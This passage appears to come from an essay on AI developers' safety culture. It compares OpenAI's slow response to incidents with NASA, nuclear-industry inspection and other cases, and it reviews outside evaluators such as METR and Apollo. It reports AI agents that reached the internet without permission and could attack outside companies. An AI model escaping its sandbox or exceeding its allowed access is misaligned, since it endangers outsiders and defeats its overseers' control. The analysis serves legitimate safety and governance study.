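Christensen's explanation also fits AI developers poorly in another way. The makers of large disk drives eventually lost sales to newcomers with small ones, which forced them to attend to the product they had neglected. There is little sign that any leading AI developer is losing customers to a newcomer because the newcomer's models are safer. A developer that spends too little on safety is therefore in a position more like NASA's than Polaroid's, because it may see nothing wrong in its accounts until it has an accident.

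Routines at these companies are only a few years old, and OpenAI has rewritten several of them since the summer. Even so, its September incident resembles the trouble at GCA, which made chip-printing machines and improved each component but neglected the connections between them. If California's account is correct, the new monitoring worked, but the step from a person's review to stopping the run failed. The danger of the message board may have been hard to recognise for a similar reason. Someone who checked the roughly 1,200 agents using it one at a time might have found little wrong with most of them.

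A log of the times of each alert and the decision that followed would show whether staff now obey the rule to pause within 30 minutes. Such logs are also the best place to look for the normalisation of deviance. If employees repeatedly extend the deadline and nothing bad happens, they may come to treat the extension as the rule.

### A lag of 84 days

OpenAI had its first usable warning by 26 May, when agents had reached the internet without permission. It announced new monitoring 84 days later, on 18 August. NASA's lag over the O-rings was about 30 times as long.

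AI changes much faster than the space shuttle did. A common measure of its progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 both Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, or 122 days. OpenAI's lag was therefore about 0.7 of a doubling. By the formula 2^(L/T), where L is the lag and T is the doubling time, task length would have grown by a factor of 1.6, for example from 10 hours to 16. With a doubling time of three months, the factor would be 1.9. Neither figure suggests that OpenAI fell far behind the technology.

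The same calculation can explain why the breach happened anyway. If an organisation's old practice works until capability has grown by a factor of F, it has T × log₂F months to adapt, where T is the number of months capability takes to double. On 26 May the old practice had already failed, because agents that were supposed to stay offline had got out. F was therefore no more than 1, and since log₂1 is 0, OpenAI had no time left to adapt. Even if models had stopped improving that day, each further day of testing would have given agents another chance to attack somebody.

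If the agents had a 10% chance of breaking into an outside company in each week of testing, the chance of at least one break-in would be 19% over two weeks and 72% over twelve. Faster reform would have reduced this risk, but stopping the tests would have reduced it immediately. After the US Navy lost the submarine Thresher, it imposed depth limits immediately and certification rules later. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before it had reformed its monitoring.

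Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. A model with an administrator's password may do far more damage than a stronger one that can do a week's work but runs on a computer with no connections. The danger depends too on how many agents are running, which safeguards are switched off, and what training has rewarded. A 60% increase in task length could leave the risk almost unchanged, or it could make a particular kind of attack possible for the first time.

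The 18 August end date for the lag is also debatable. An announcement doesn't show that daily practice has changed, and another model got online on 20 September, 117 days after the first warning. If the lag lasted until 18 November, when OpenAI described training without live internet access, it was 176 days, long enough for task length to grow by a factor of 2.7.

The gauge company could only shorten its own lag, because other firms were improving the sensor. An AI developer can also delay training its next model, which gives it more time to adapt.

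### Caution that starts late

Two writers warned in 2023 that slowing down would be hard. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* that the field lacked both standard safety practices and agreement on which risks mattered most, and that changing any culture is difficult. Raymond Arnold's LessWrong post, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, examined the assumption in many plans for safe AI that a company will use each new model cautiously and stop when it sees danger. Arnold argued that this requires employees who believe in the precautions, since others will find ways round them, and managers who recognise when to stop even if stopping ruins their plans. He thought a company should build these abilities well before it needed them.

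Several developers have stopped work, OpenAI at short notice, which partly contradicts Arnold. But their pauses have lasted days or weeks, and Arnold was most concerned about an indefinite pause, when hundreds of researchers have nothing to do and investors are asking questions. He and Manheim also had few cases from AI to draw on, so their argument rests mainly on what was known about other organisations. Dierickx and Cool's work suggests that AI developers would have the same difficulty, because trust and experience take time to build. But a young company with short-lived routines may have less to unlearn.

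Competition makes it harder for a developer to decide to stop. Developers would keep their places if they all waited six weeks, but one that waited alone would lose six weeks to the others. This is why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Some employees want the government to solve the problem. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition, organised in the summer of 2026, asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers.

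Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes slowing the whole industry. Tom's Hardware reports that he called Amodei's concerns a distraction and said that laboratories running unsafe experiments should be shut down. He also pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face. Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, so he has an interest in avoiding a slowdown, but liability would at least fall only on careless developers.

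Rivalry can also spread good practice. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators much deeper access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day.

### Outside evaluators and nuclear inspectors

Before letting outside evaluators in, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's terms then became more generous. On 15 October 2026, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations.

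| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware and offices, free to publish apart from narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Limited access, needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models undermine efforts to align or control them | Six people for four months, free to explain the limits on their work |
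| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

Anthropic says it has mostly kept its promise. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, but Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction.

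OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a different, weaker commitment and didn't mention Altman's.

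The dismissed employees had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR or give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI still works with METR. Narrower access is harder to rule out, because nobody outside the company knows what access it would otherwise have offered.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a similar task, but AI developers lack some of the conditions that made it effective. INPO borrowed some of its inspectors from other plants. Most American utilities at the time served separate territories, so they lost nothing by letting a neighbour's engineer inspect their plants. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so an Anthropic engineer could hardly spend two weeks in OpenAI's research department. METR, which works inside both companies, could pass some lessons between them if its confidentiality terms allow it.

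INPO's inspectors also returned every couple of years for decades, whether or not the plant's owner had liked the previous visit. According to CNA, experts are concerned that AI developers choose their own reviewers. A developer that dislikes a report could choose a different evaluator next time, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one protection, an agreement that lets Apollo publicly disclose the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers can then consider what the evaluators were allowed to see when judging a favourable report.

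The largest difference is in enforcement. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO's criticism achieved little until the government regulator ordered a shutdown. AI evaluators can embarrass a developer, and their findings might help in a lawsuit such as California's. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its assessments support its commitments under the accord, so even a voluntary agreement may have had some effect.

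Illinois has gone further by legally requiring audits of frontier developers. A legal duty is harder for a developer to drop than a promise when a rival is catching up. But Peach Bottom's managers had plenty of critical reports, and what the Illinois audits change in daily work will depend largely on what happens to a developer that gets a bad audit.
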